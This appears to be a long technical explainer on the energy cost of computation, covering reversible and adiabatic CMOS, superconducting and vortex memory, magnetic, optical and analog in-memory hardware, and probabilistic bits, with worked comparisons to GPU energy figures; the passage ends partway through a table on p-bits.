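In an adiabatic circuit, a transistor must never turn on while there is a voltage across it or turn off while a current flows through it. Frank and colleagues call a violation of the first rule a "spark". If a wire at voltage V suddenly meets a supply at zero, it loses all its stored energy, ½CV², however slow the rest of the circuit is.

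An AND gate shows what the rules require. Put two transistors in series between the wire and a ramping supply, which engineers call a power-clock, and let the two inputs control them:

1. The wire and the power-clock both start at zero, and the inputs settle.
2. The power-clock ramps up to V. The wire follows it only if both inputs are 1.
3. The next gate reads the wire.
4. The power-clock ramps back down. If the wire is charged, its charge flows back into the supply.

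Suppose one input changes from 1 to 0 after the second step. Its transistor turns off and strands the charge on the wire. When the transistor next turns on, the power-clock is at zero, and the charge's energy becomes heat. The inputs must therefore hold their values until the gate has undone its output.

Thornton explains that when an adiabatic gate erases information, it loses energy on the scale of CV², far more than Landauer's kT ln 2, because no conducting path remains for the charge to return. The DRAM cell has the same problem, since its transistor releases a charge of unknown size. If each ramp loses a thousandth of the energy that ordinary switching does, one ordinary discharge for every thousand ramps doubles the heat. A designer therefore needs reversible logic long before Landauer's bound becomes relevant.

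The standard reversible version of AND is the Toffoli gate. It is the three-bit gate from the earlier example, which leaves its first two bits alone and flips the third if both are 1. When the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND:

| Before (a, b, third bit) | After | Third bit now holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 AND 0 = 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 AND 1 = 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 AND 0 = 0 |
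| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |

The four rows end in four different states, so the gate loses no information. If the third bit starts at 1, the gate changes 1, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 0 and leaves the other three patterns unchanged, so all eight inputs give different outputs.

The series circuit above is simpler than a full Toffoli gate because it works only when the output wire starts at 0, which a designer can guarantee. In *Back to the Future* (2018), Frank calls such gates conditionally reversible and argues that the traditional theory was too restrictive because it ignored them.

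### Losses that a slow ramp does not remove

Frank and colleagues point out that almost all published "adiabatic" CMOS designs break the switching rules somewhere. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated one popular design, PFAL, with transistor models for chip maker TSMC's 16-nanometer process. In PFAL, the transistor that returns charge to the supply turns off once the power-clock falls below its threshold voltage, and the charge still on the wire goes to ground. Thornton's tables list this kind of loss for two other designs, at about 10% per cycle, but list none for PFAL. The simulations showed it in PFAL too, along with a previously unreported loss in which both output wires start to charge and the gate then dumps the charge from the wrong one.

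At 1 volt and 100 megahertz, positive feedback adiabatic logic (PFAL) used 5.2 times less energy than CMOS for a NOT gate, 3.7 times less for an AND gate and 3.6 times less for an XOR gate. A PFAL multiplier for 2-bit numbers used 4.9 times less at 0.9 volts and the same frequency. A PFAL circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers used at most 2.1 times less.

These comparisons assume that the CMOS gates switch in every cycle. PFAL has to charge one of its two output wires in every cycle, but a CMOS gate uses switching energy only when its output changes. On random data an AND gate's output is 1 a quarter of the time, so it changes in 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5% of cycles. That would reduce the AND gate's saving from 3.7 times to about 1.4 times.

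Older designs gave similar results. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites simulated energy savings of about 10 times for a design in a 0.35-micrometer process, and measured savings of about 5 times for another in a 0.13-micrometer process.

### Compute, copy, uncompute

Reversible gates leave intermediate results behind, and an adiabatic chip cannot simply overwrite them. Bennett's procedure clears them by running the calculation forward, copying the answer, and then running the calculation backward.

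The 4-bit multiplier has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. Making it reversible requires Toffoli gates and a simpler reversible gate, the controlled-NOT, which flips one bit if another is 1.

| Part | Number | Toffoli gates | Controlled-NOT gates | Blank bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Full adder | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Half adder | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forward run | | 36 | 20 | 28 |

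After the forward run, 8 of the 28 formerly blank bits hold the product and the other 20 hold leftovers. Eight controlled-NOT gates copy the product onto 8 more blank bits. The backward run then uses another 56 gates to reset the original 28 bits to blank. In total, the multiplication takes 120 gates instead of 56 and needs 28 bits of temporary workspace.

Bennett's remedy for the large workspace that long calculations need is to save a snapshot after each segment, but this requires room for all the snapshots. In 1989 he described a way to store fewer. To get through two segments, the machine runs the first and saves a snapshot, runs the second and saves another, then runs the first in reverse to clear its snapshot. This takes three runs instead of two. Each segment can itself be split in two and handled the same way. With ten levels of splitting, 1,024 segments take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, but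 the machine stores at most 11 snapshots at a time.

This is 58 times as many runs as the plain calculation needs, which would turn a tenfold saving per gate into a loss. An adiabatic chip therefore needs calculations with short chains of intermediate results.

### What this means for multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication suits reversible logic well because it consists of many short multiply-and-adds. The weight and the input stay in memory, so a reversible chip can do the following for each one:

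1. Compute the product in a blank workspace.
2. Add it to the running total with a reversible adder, which clears its own carry bits.
3. Uncompute the product, which leaves the workspace blank for the next one.

The addition replaces Bennett's copying step. The multiplier needs only its 28 bits of workspace, however large the matrices are. The number of gate operations roughly doubles, so a tenfold saving per gate becomes about a fivefold saving overall.

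By the earlier count, rounding each total of 1,000 products to 4 bits discards only about 0.02 bits per multiply-and-add, and each multiply-and-add takes more than a hundred gate operations. The chip could therefore discard those bits in the ordinary way, dissipating the full ½CV² for each, and its total energy use would barely rise unless its other gates were thousands of times more efficient than CMOS.

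The saving applies only to the parts of a chip that work adiabatically. By the earlier estimate, an H100 would need 827 watts to run its arithmetic and memory at full speed, including 514 for arithmetic. If the arithmetic used no energy, the memory would still draw 313 watts, so the total would fall by a factor of only 2.6.

### The resonator

A power-clock has to deliver the charge for a whole chip and take it back, up to a billion times a second. If an ordinary circuit generated the voltage ramps, it would turn the returning energy into heat. Designers therefore use a resonator, usually an inductor, which is a coiled or winding wire that stores energy while current flows through it. The inductor is connected to the logic's capacitance, and energy swings back and forth between the two. A small external supply replaces the energy lost in each swing.

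*Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* defines the resonator's quality factor Q as the peak energy stored on the logic divided by the energy the resonator loses per cycle. If the logic loses a fraction x of that peak energy per cycle, total energy use falls by a factor of about 1/(x + 1/Q). With a perfect resonator, logic that loses only 1% would use 100 times less energy. With a Q of 13, the reduction is 1/(0.01 + 0.077) ≈ 11.5 times.

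DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, calculated Q for copper inductors that would fit on top of an example chip of one square centimeter that uses 100 watts at 1 volt and 1 gigahertz. A reversible version of the chip would need nearly the same flow of energy, because its wires and gates have about the same capacitance. Q is about 6 for inductors made of strips that wind back and forth, and about 13 for spiral ones. These values are upper limits on the total saving, before counting any loss in the logic.

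DeBenedictis counts about a dozen adiabatic test chips since the early 1990s, none of which led to a commercial product, and blames the inductors. Most of those projects used inductors outside the chip, which don't shrink with the transistors. DeBenedictis proposes making inductors from a superconducting material that stores energy in the motion of its electrons instead of in a magnetic field, so they can sit close together. One or two layers of this material could power the chips that control some quantum computers, at about 4 K. An AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers, which nobody can yet manufacture. The paper relies on calculations and simulations, and DeBenedictis has applied for a patent on related circuits.

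The resonator's load also changes with the data, because different wires charge in each cycle. When DeBenedictis simulated this effect, the circuit recycled 29/30 of its energy.

The simulations by Łukowski and colleagues show how much a resonator can add to the energy used. Their circuit had four clock signals, each a quarter of a cycle apart, and used inductors outside the chip. The NOT gate used almost the same energy with this supply as with an ideal one. But the oscillator itself drew 1.34 milliwatts at 0.9 volts and 3 gigahertz with no gates attached:

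1.34 × 10⁻³ ÷ (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ J per cycle

The oscillator could drive about 256 gates on each of its four signals before the signals' timing shifted badly. Its own loss, divided among those 1,024 gates, is 0.44 fJ per gate per cycle. The NOT gate used about 0.1 fJ at its best trade-off between energy and speed, which was 0.6 volts and nearly 8 gigahertz. The two figures come from different voltages and frequencies, so the comparison is rough, but the oscillator probably loses more than the logic saves. The reported savings of up to 5.2 times don't include this loss. Łukowski and colleagues suggest using the gates' own capacitance in the resonator instead of a separate capacitor, which might reduce the loss.

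### Vaire's Ice River chip

Vaire Computing, a London startup that Earley and Rodolfo Rosini founded in 2021, built a test chip called Ice River that contains both reversible logic and a resonator. Frank describes it as the first physical chip to combine the two, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank patented a resonator design for reversible chips in 2023 and joined Vaire in 2024.

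Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that a foundry was still making the chip in a 22-nanometer CMOS process. Earley told Clarke that the company had put most of its effort into the resonator and had kept the logic, which consisted of shift registers and adders, simple and unoptimized. Clarke's account makes clear that the 50% saving was predicted by simulations, although Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI*, attributed it to initial tests.

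The measured savings were smaller. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarizes an EE Times article, gives Earley's figures for a data rate of 500 megahertz. The "energy-recovery factor" is the energy a standard square-wave supply would dissipate divided by the energy the resonator dissipated.

| Circuit | Energy-recovery factor | Energy compared with a square-wave supply |
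|---|---|---|
| Array of capacitors | 1.77 | 56%, a saving of 44% |
| Adder | 1.41 | 71%, a saving of 29% |
| Simulated prediction | 2 | 50%, a saving of 50% |

Science News dates the test to August and reports an energy saving of around 30% compared with a regular chip doing the same computation. Both descriptions rely on Vaire's own measurements, but they differ on what the chip was compared with. A reversible adder on a square-wave supply probably uses more energy than a well-designed ordinary adder, because it has more wires to charge. Earley told Clarke that the second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area as well as energy recovery, which suggests the first was not competitive with ordinary CMOS.

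The capacitor array contains no logic, so its result probably measures losses in the resonator and its wiring, which also account for most of the adder's energy use. By the ramp formula, a wire with an RC of 10 picoseconds could use about 25 times less energy at 500 megahertz with four ramps per cycle. Ice River shows that a resonator built into a standard chip can recover some energy, but the chip saves far less than the logic alone would allow.

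Aatmesh Shrivastava, an outside engineer at Northeastern University, called the result exciting in Science News but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. DeBenedictis, also an outside engineer, told the magazine that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anybody before, but that scaling up and recovering more energy remained a challenge.

Vaire received more press attention in 2026, but its page lists no new chip measurements. The page lists a September profile from MIT Technology Review, which named Earley one of its 2026 Innovators Under 35. Situational Intelligence (2026) carries the article under the title *This founder is teaching chips how to recycle (their energy)*. It introduces Earley as someone who regards waste heat as a design choice rather than as inevitable.

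eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* describes the company's much larger figure as a target, an AI processor with nearly 4,000 times greater energy efficiency. If all of that gain had to come from adiabatic switching with eight ramps per clock period, the √r/8 rule would require transistors with an on/off ratio of about a billion, more than 150 times the roadmap's figure for 2025. The resonator would also need a Q above 4,000, compared with 13 for DeBenedictis's best copper inductor. Other improvements to the processor could supply part of the gain, but Ice River's factor of 1.41 is not evidence that the target can be reached.

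### Wires, clocks, area and design tools

Igor Markov, a computer scientist then at the University of Michigan, raised engineering objections to reversible computing in 2014. They concern long wires and their repeaters, the distribution of clock signals, chip area and the lack of design tools. Frank has partly answered these objections over several papers, and recent circuits give some idea of how serious each problem is.

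Long wires are difficult because both their resistance and their capacitance grow with length, so RC grows with the square of the length. Current thins out along a wire as it charges, which reduces the heat to a third of the ramp formula's value. Suppose a wire has 1 kilohm and 0.2 picofarads per millimeter, and the ramp takes 1 nanosecond. A one-millimeter wire then loses:

⅓ × (0.2 ns ÷ 1 ns) × CV² ≈ 0.067 CV²

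An adiabatic chip loses about 0.067 CV² driving a one-millimeter wire, 7.5 times less than the ½CV² lost in ordinary switching. A three-millimeter wire has nine times the RC, so the loss rises to 0.6 CV² and the saving disappears. Ordinary chips split long wires with repeaters, gates that pass the signal on at full strength, but ordinary repeaters discharge to ground. An adiabatic chip has to use clocked buffers instead, and each one adds delay and more load on the power-clock.

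Distributing the power-clock is harder than distributing an ordinary clock because it carries energy as well as timing. Ordinary chips use amplifying buffers to keep the clock signal sharp, but those buffers would waste the energy that a reversible chip is meant to recover. Ice River sends its ramps through passive wiring, which tends to distort and weaken them over long distances. DeBenedictis proposes placing many small resonators directly above the logic, so the current travels only a short distance.

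Reversible circuits also take up more area. In the design by Frank and colleagues, each signal needs four wires, and the chip needs eight power-clocks. The PFAL circuits of Łukowski and colleagues use two wires per signal. Each gate runs on its own clock signal, so a value that a later stage needs must pass through extra buffers to arrive on time. In their 4-bit comparator, 11 of the 22 gates are such buffers. Uncomputation needs either more gates or more time on the same gates.

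Frank and colleagues accept these overheads but argue that the benefits of reversible chips will eventually outweigh them. Their argument depends on transistors continuing to get cheaper and on manufacturers being able to stack more of them in layers. A reversible chip could then make up for its low speed with more transistors, and its lower heat would let engineers pack them closely. This is a forecast about manufacturing cost, and no one has yet tested it with a reversible chip.

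Design tools have improved the most. *Design Automation for Adiabatic Circuits* (Zulehner, Frank and Wille, 2018) presents an automated method that uses conditionally reversible gates to avoid some of the overhead of full Toffoli logic. In August 2026 Thornton released an open-source program that turns an ordinary circuit description into an adiabatic one, choosing each change by its estimated effect on energy. On 20 circuits not used to develop the program, optional extra passes improved 15 of the 19 that it could compare, and the median energy fell to 0.91 of the program's default result. That figure leaves out the energy used to generate the clocks and is not a comparison with CMOS. Vaire's engineers still designed Ice River partly by hand.

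## Comparing superconducting, magnetic, optical, analog and probabilistic hardware

Reversible CMOS still uses transistors but is designed to recover their charge. Other designs replace the transistor, the wire or the memory cell with a different physical medium. Each one cuts a different part of a chip's energy use. How useful it is depends on whether Landauer's bound still applies, how much energy the supporting equipment adds, and how much of the claimed saving anyone has measured on a real device.

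### Cooling does not lower the floor

Landauer's bound is proportional to temperature, so a colder chip seems to have a lower floor. At 4.2 K, the boiling point of liquid helium, it is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 4.2 × 0.693 ≈ 4.0 × 10⁻²³ J

This is 71 times lower than at 300 K. But the heat has to leave the cold space, and a refrigerator needs work to move it to a warmer one. The second law sets the minimum, known as the Carnot limit. Heat Q leaving a chip at temperature T_cold carries entropy Q/T_cold. To deliver at least that much entropy to a room at T_warm, the refrigerator must release heat of at least Q × T_warm/T_cold. For one erased bit:

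4.02 × 10⁻²³ × (300 ÷ 4.2) ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J

Cooling a chip does not lower the energy floor if its heat ends up in a room at 300 K. The chip's temperature cancels out, and the minimum heat reaching the room is still kT ln 2 per erased bit, with T = 300 K.

At 4.2 K, the Carnot limit is 70 watts of work for each watt of heat removed, but real refrigerators need much more. The helium plants at CERN's Large Hadron Collider need roughly 250 watts, and a small laboratory cooler roughly 5,000. The table adds this work to the heat of one erasure. The last column is for a device that needs five times Landauer's bound at its own temperature.

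| Refrigerator | Work per watt removed | Erasure at the 4.2 K bound, compared with the 300 K bound | Erasure at five times the 4.2 K bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnot limit | 70 W | 1 | 5 |
| Very large helium plant | about 250 W | 3.5 | 18 |
| Small laboratory cooler | about 5,000 W | 70 | 350 |

### What superconducting logic saves

Superconducting chips can still use less energy than CMOS, because CMOS is so far above the bound. Their switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. When the current through it exceeds a critical value, the junction sends out a short voltage pulse that carries one flux quantum, the smallest unit of magnetic flux that a superconducting loop can hold (2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers). The heat is about the critical current times the flux quantum. For a typical 100 microamps:

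10⁻⁴ × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ J

Cooling with a large helium plant raises this to about 52 aJ, three times the 16 aJ a modern transistor uses to switch. A gate needs several junctions, so ordinary superconducting logic saves little switching energy.

Superconducting hardware saves much more energy on wires. A superconducting wire can carry a pulse across a chip with almost no loss, whereas a CMOS chip loses about 25 fJ for each random bit it sends one millimeter. If five junctions switch to send and receive the pulse, the total is about 0.26 fJ including refrigeration, roughly a hundredth of the CMOS figure.

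Superconducting gates can also recover energy by switching gradually, as adiabatic CMOS does. In 2019 a group at Yokohama National University measured about 24 kT per junction, or 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ J, in an 8-bit adder at 4.2 K. Including the energy needed to cool the chip with a large helium plant raises this to 0.35 aJ, about 45 times less than the transistor uses.

Neither saving reduces the energy needed to fetch data from ordinary memory. Rubin's memory will use about 6.7 pJ per bit delivered, however little energy the logic uses, and every cable from the warm memory leaks heat into the cold space. A superconducting AI chip therefore needs a dense memory that works at 4 K, but existing 4 K memories store each bit in a superconducting loop that is hard to shrink.

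### A bit stored in a superconducting vortex

In October 2026 several news outlets covered an experiment on a much smaller cold memory bit. A magnetic field can enter some superconductors only as thin tubes called vortices, each carrying one flux quantum with a current circling around it. A defect can trap a vortex. Two defects close together create two dips in the vortex's energy with a hump between them, so its position can store a bit, as the position of Landauer's particle does.

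Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) cooled a strip of niobium film, 55 nanometers thick and 10 micrometers wide, to 4.2 K and isolated one vortex in an area of at least 5 by 5 micrometers. An alternating current through the strip pushed the vortex back and forth, with a force of about 65 femtonewtons at 0.5 milliamps. The team then searched for places with two dips and added a steady current to balance them.

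The heat was too small for a thermometer. Their sensor, a superconducting loop about 250 nanometers across on the end of a sharp tip, could detect 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts. The best vortex bit releases about 1,700 times less than that, even at the top frequency of 150 kilohertz. The team instead used the same sensor to measure the vortex's magnetic field from 300 nanometers above, which revealed movements as small as about 0.3 nanometers. If the vortex follows the force exactly, the force gets back on the return trip all the work it did on the way out. If the vortex lags, some work becomes heat:

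work per cycle = π × force × lagging part of the movement, along the direction of the force

With a force of 100 femtonewtons and a lagging part of the displacement of 0.5 nanometers, the work is π × 10⁻¹³ × 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²² J, about four times Landauer's bound at 4.2 K.

Below a critical force the vortex stayed in one dip, and the team detected no work. Above it, the vortex crossed the hump twice per cycle, each time falling into the far dip and releasing heat. The work then stayed nearly constant even when the current pushed harder. It varied between defects, from about four times the bound in the best pair of dips to about 750 times the bound (3 × 10⁻²⁰ J) in another.

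The best measured value, four times the bound, is the energy of a full sine-wave cycle, not of an erasure. Each cycle drives the vortex from a known position across the hump and back. An erasure starts from a random position, so it needs one crossing half the time and none otherwise. A full cycle therefore takes four times as much work as an erasure, provided the vortex doesn't hop by itself. Dividing the best measured value by four, which would put an erasure right at the bound, isn't valid because the vortex in those dips does hop by itself. Fridman and colleagues couldn't measure an erasure because their method needs a continuous sine wave. They simulated one instead, averaging 1,000 runs from random starting positions, and got about five times the bound at 150 kilohertz.

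Some slow cycles took less work than Landauer's bound. In these cycles the vortex had time to hop at random between the dips. The first quarter of the cycle squeezed it into one dip and released heat, and the next quarter let it spread out again and absorb heat. The dips didn't store a bit at that speed, so the result doesn't violate the bound.

The same hopping is the main weakness of the best bit. The barrier between its dips is about 21 kT, and the team measured about 7,000 random hops a second, so it would hold data for about 0.14 milliseconds. The 750-times pair has a barrier of about 129 kT and would practically never lose its data. If the same factor of four applies, erasing it would take about 190 times the bound at 4.2 K, or about 650 times the room-temperature bound when the energy for cooling by a large helium plant is included. The measurements don't yet show a bit that is both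 stable and close to the minimum.

Fridman and colleagues estimate that a vortex needs about 4 nanoseconds to move between the dips, which would allow their device to run at 250 megahertz while using about ten times the energy of the bound. The device has no circuits for writing or reading individual bits. In *Word and bit line operation of a 1x1 μm2 superconducting vortex-based memory* (2023), Golod, Morlet-Decarnin and Krasnov describe an earlier vortex cell that has them. At that cell's size of one square micrometer per bit, the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would cover 0.64 square meters.

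Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, noted that refrigeration shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. A large helium plant would reduce it to about 4,000-fold, and a small cooler to about 200-fold.

### Magnetic memory

A magnetic bit keeps its value without power, so it avoids the leakage of SRAM and the constant rewriting of DRAM. It does not reduce the energy used for arithmetic. The usual device, a magnetic tunnel junction, has two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. Its resistance is low when the layers point in the same direction and high when they point in opposite directions. A current flips one layer to write a bit.

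Landauer's bound applies in full to magnetic memory. Hong's nanomagnets came near it when the magnetic field was swept very slowly, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe simulations in which elongated magnets under 100 nanometers reach it, but only when erasure is slow. *Altermagnetic spintronics* (2025) notes that magnetic bits have operated at the bound only with switching times above a microsecond, while commercial magnetic memory runs at gigahertz speeds.

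In a fast magnetic write, the current produces heat equal to the current squared times the resistance times the pulse length. One existing device uses about 0.4 pJ to switch in 270 picoseconds, and nearly all of that energy heats the metal that carries the current. The total is 140 million times Landauer's bound and about 1.6 million times the 60 kT energy barrier that a magnetic bit typically needs to keep its data for years.

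Shorter pulses can reduce the energy needed to switch a magnet, up to a point. *All-electric picosecond field-free spin-orbit torque switching in magnetic trilayers* (2026) reports switching a magnet with 6.4-picosecond pulses, using 10,000 times less energy per unit of area than with 100-microsecond pulses. The picosecond pulses are about 16 million times shorter, so if the resistance is the same, the square of the current must have risen by a factor of 16 million ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1,600, and the current about 40-fold. Shortening the pulse saves energy only while the current rises by less than the square root of the factor by which the pulse shortens.

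Another approach uses voltage and very little current. In *Interface-engineered voltage-driven magnetic tunnel junctions with ultra-low-energy magnetization switching* (2025), pulses of about 100 picoseconds switched a junction more than 60% of the time. A memory would have to check each write and repeat the failures. At a 60% success rate, it would need up to 38 attempts to reduce the error rate to one in 10¹⁵. A stronger sideways magnetic field speeds up switching but lowers the barrier that preserves the data.

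Researchers in Tokyo reported a fast non-volatile switch in *Science* in May 2026. The University of Tokyo's *Non-volatile quantum switching devices operating at ultra-high speed and ultra-low power consumption* describes switching it with 60-picosecond current pulses from a telecommunications laser paired with a light detector. Tom's Hardware's *Laser-driven spintronic memory device switches 1,000 times faster than DRAM*, which appears to cover the same work, reports switching in 40 picoseconds. It adds that the devices are small laboratory structures and still need an external magnetic field to switch reliably.

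### Shaped magnetic pulses

Early magnetic memories used magnetic fields to write data, but designers abandoned this method because fields take a lot of energy and are hard to confine to one bit. Badarneh, Cai and Santos (2026), in *Optimal Control Drives Ultrafast and Energy‐Efficient Magnetization Switching*, calculated how much energy a better pulse could save. They simulated 50-nanometer-wide squares of three magnetic materials that form sheets a few atoms thick.

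A conventional pulse applies a field opposite to the magnetization until the magnet reverses. The calculated pulse stays at right angles to the magnetization and turns with it, like a microwave field with a changing frequency. It is strongest in the first half of the reversal, when friction in the magnet opposes the turn. In the second half, the magnet relaxes toward its new direction by itself. For a reversal in 4 picoseconds, the calculated pulse lowers the peak field from more than 160 teslas to 4.6.

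| Switching time | Energy with the shaped pulse | Multiple of the bound at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 ps | 9.7 to 0.94 nJ | 3.4 trillion to 330 billion |
| 140 ps | 6.5 pJ | 2.3 billion |
| about 270 ps | 3 pJ | 1 billion |
| 5 to 10 ns | 6 to 12 fJ, in materials with low magnetic friction | 2 to 4 million |

Conventional fields need 43 to 91 nJ at the fastest speeds, so shaping the pulse saves a great deal of energy compared with other field-driven writing. The paper also claims an advantage over current-driven devices, but by its own figures this does not hold at 270 picoseconds, where the shaped pulse needs 3 pJ and the existing current-driven device needs 0.4 pJ. All the shaped-pulse results are simulations, and Badarneh and colleagues designed the pulses for magnets at absolute zero.

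Even a perfect magnetic cell would save little energy in a busy AI chip, because the chip would still have to move each bit after reading it, and that movement takes most of the energy of a memory read on an A100. Magnetic memory could save more if it were dense enough to sit next to the arithmetic units, which would shorten the wires.

### Light for moving data

An optical link turns an electrical signal into light, sends it through a glass fiber or a channel on a chip, and turns it back at the far end. The light loses very little energy on the way, so the energy used hardly depends on distance. Landauer's bound sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, but detecting the bit reliably takes a minimum amount of light.

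Light arrives in packets called photons. At the usual wavelength of 1.55 micrometers, each one carries 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, or 31 kT at room temperature. Suppose a pulse means 1 and darkness means 0. Photons from a laser arrive at random, so a pulse with N photons on average is empty with probability e^(−N), and the receiver then reads a 1 as a 0. If half the bits are 1s, an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ needs N ≈ 34, or 17 photons per bit on average:

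17 × 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ J

This is about 760 times Landauer's bound, for a perfect detector that receives every photon.

Real optical links use millions of times more energy, mostly in the equipment at each end. Lasers waste most of their electricity, and the link also needs a modulator to switch the light, an amplifier for the weak signal and circuits that combine many slow streams of bits into a fast one. NVIDIA said in 2025 that an ordinary plug-in optical module used 30 watts to carry 1.6 × 10¹² bits per second, and that building the optics into the switch cut this to 9 watts. That works out to 19 and 5.6 pJ per bit.

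The saving therefore depends on the distance. A random bit loses about 25 fJ per millimeter of wire on a chip, so an optical link at 5.6 pJ breaks even at:

5.6 × 10⁻¹² ÷ 25 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 220 mm

An H100 is about 28 millimeters wide, so optical links that use this much energy per bit can't replace the wires inside it. They compete well between racks, where electrical signals fade quickly. Between neighboring chips, optical and electrical links use similar amounts of energy, since an A100's electrical links use about 8 pJ per bit.

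### Light for multiplying

Optical hardware can use light to multiply and add. If the brightness of a beam represents an input, and a filter lets through a fraction equal to a weight, the brightness of the emerging light represents their product. A detector that collects many such beams adds the products. The filter stays set for the next input, so the hardware doesn't have to fetch the weight again, which avoids most of the data movement in a digital multiplier.

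The light itself needs little energy. A detector that receives n photons on average sees random variations of about √n. To tell 2^b brightness levels apart, √n has to be at least 2^b, so the detector needs about 4^b photons. Every extra bit of precision quadruples the light:

- 4 bits: 256 photons, or 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ J
- 8 bits: 65,536 photons, or 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ J

If the detector adds 1,000 products, the 8-bit case uses 8.4 aJ per multiply-and-add. Rubin uses 0.2 to 0.26 pJ per FP8 multiply-and-add, over 20,000 times more.

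Conversion uses up most of this advantage. The rest of the computer is digital, so a converter has to turn each input into a voltage that controls the light, and another has to turn each detector's signal back into bits. For a matrix with N rows and N columns, 2N conversions serve N² multiply-and-adds. If each conversion takes 1 pJ, a plausible figure for 8 bits, the energy per multiply-and-add is:

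2 pJ ÷ N = 31 fJ for N = 64, and 2 fJ for N = 1,000

The result assumes the weights stay in place. If a model doesn't fit on the chip, the chip must load new weights, and each one needs its own memory access and conversion. Large matrices are also hard to build because light fades as it passes through many components.

Lightmatter, a US company, reported measurements of a complete photonic processor in *Nature* in 2025. It performed 65.5 × 10¹² operations per second in a 16-bit format, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light:

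79.6 ÷ (65.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.2 pJ per operation

The H100 GPU uses 0.71 pJ per FP16 operation at its peak speed. The number formats differ, but the measured optical processor shows no energy advantage over a GPU, even though its light uses only 2% of the power.

### Analog arithmetic inside the memory

Analog in-memory computing applies the same idea to electric current. The chip stores each weight as the conductance of a device, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The devices sit in a grid called a crossbar, and the inputs arrive as voltages along the rows. Each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up on the column wires. Reading a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns once performs 65,536 multiply-and-adds without moving any weights.

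Moving weights takes nearly all the energy when an A100 generates text for one user. An analog crossbar avoids this by storing the weights as conductances, but it still has to receive inputs, send out results and read the stored record of the conversation, all of which change too often to be stored that way.

Thermal noise sets the price of precision. A capacitor that samples the output signal has random voltage variations whose average square is kT/C. To separate 2^b levels across a voltage V, the noise must be small compared with the step V/2^b. Engineers commonly allow noise equal to the converter's own rounding error, whose average square is one-twelfth of the step squared. The energy is then:

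CV² = 12 × 4^b × kT

The minimum energy is 3.3 fJ per output at 8 bits and 13 aJ at 4 bits, so each added bit again multiplies it by four. An actual converter at 1 pJ uses about 300 times the 8-bit minimum, but in a column of 256 devices, 256 multiply-and-adds share that energy, which comes to about 4 fJ each.

Variation among the devices is harder to fix. Suppose each stored weight is off by a random 5%. A sum of 256 products is still off by about 5%, because products of random sign partly cancel each other, just as the errors do. The sum is typically about √256 = 16 times the size of one product, and the errors add up to about 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 times that size. A 5% error is equivalent to about 4 bits of precision.

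IBM's HERMES chip is a hardware test of these trade-offs. It has 64 crossbars of phase-change memory, whose material conducts well when its atoms are ordered and poorly when they are jumbled. Katti and colleagues list it beside the H100 and other chips.

| Chip | Efficiency (10¹² operations per joule) | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES, reading in four phases for precision | 2.48 | 0.40 pJ |
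| HERMES, reading in one phase | 9.76 | 0.10 pJ |
| H100, 8-bit, with skipped zeros | 5.65 | 0.18 pJ |
| H100, 8-bit, without skipped zeros | 2.8 | 0.35 pJ |

Katti and colleagues use the figure in the third row. The fourth row halves it, which makes HERMES about 3.5 times more efficient than the H100 at low precision and slightly less efficient at high precision. HERMES uses an older manufacturing process, 14 nanometers against the H100's 5, so a newer version might do better. But Rubin uses 0.10 to 0.13 pJ per FP8 operation, so digital chips have already caught up with HERMES's low-precision figure.

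Capacity is a bigger obstacle. HERMES holds about 4.2 million weights, so a model with a trillion weights would need roughly 240,000 of these chips, with a total area of 34 square meters. Katti and colleagues list low density and the variability of phase-change memory among the main limits, and treat converters as secondary.

Analog circuits are not always efficient, either. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University with analog models of nerve cells, performs 9.29 × 10⁹ operations per joule, or 108 pJ per operation, about 300 times as much energy as the H100 uses. Among the chips in the same comparison that are measured in the same unit as the H100, the most efficient is Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip that keeps its memory close to its arithmetic circuits.

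### Using thermal noise to draw samples

A digital logic signal carries thousands of kT of energy so that thermal noise can't disturb it. When an AI program needs a random choice, the chip calculates a pseudorandom number. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023) proposes using the noise in a physical circuit as the source of randomness instead.

The basic part is a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, a circuit that keeps switching between 0 and 1 at random. An input voltage tilts the odds in the same way as raising one of the two dips does for Landauer's particle. Connections between p-bits let each one tilt its neighbors. If two p-bits have 2.2 kT less energy when they agree than when they differ, they settle into these odds:

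| First p-bit | Second p-bit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% |
| 1 | 1 | 45% |
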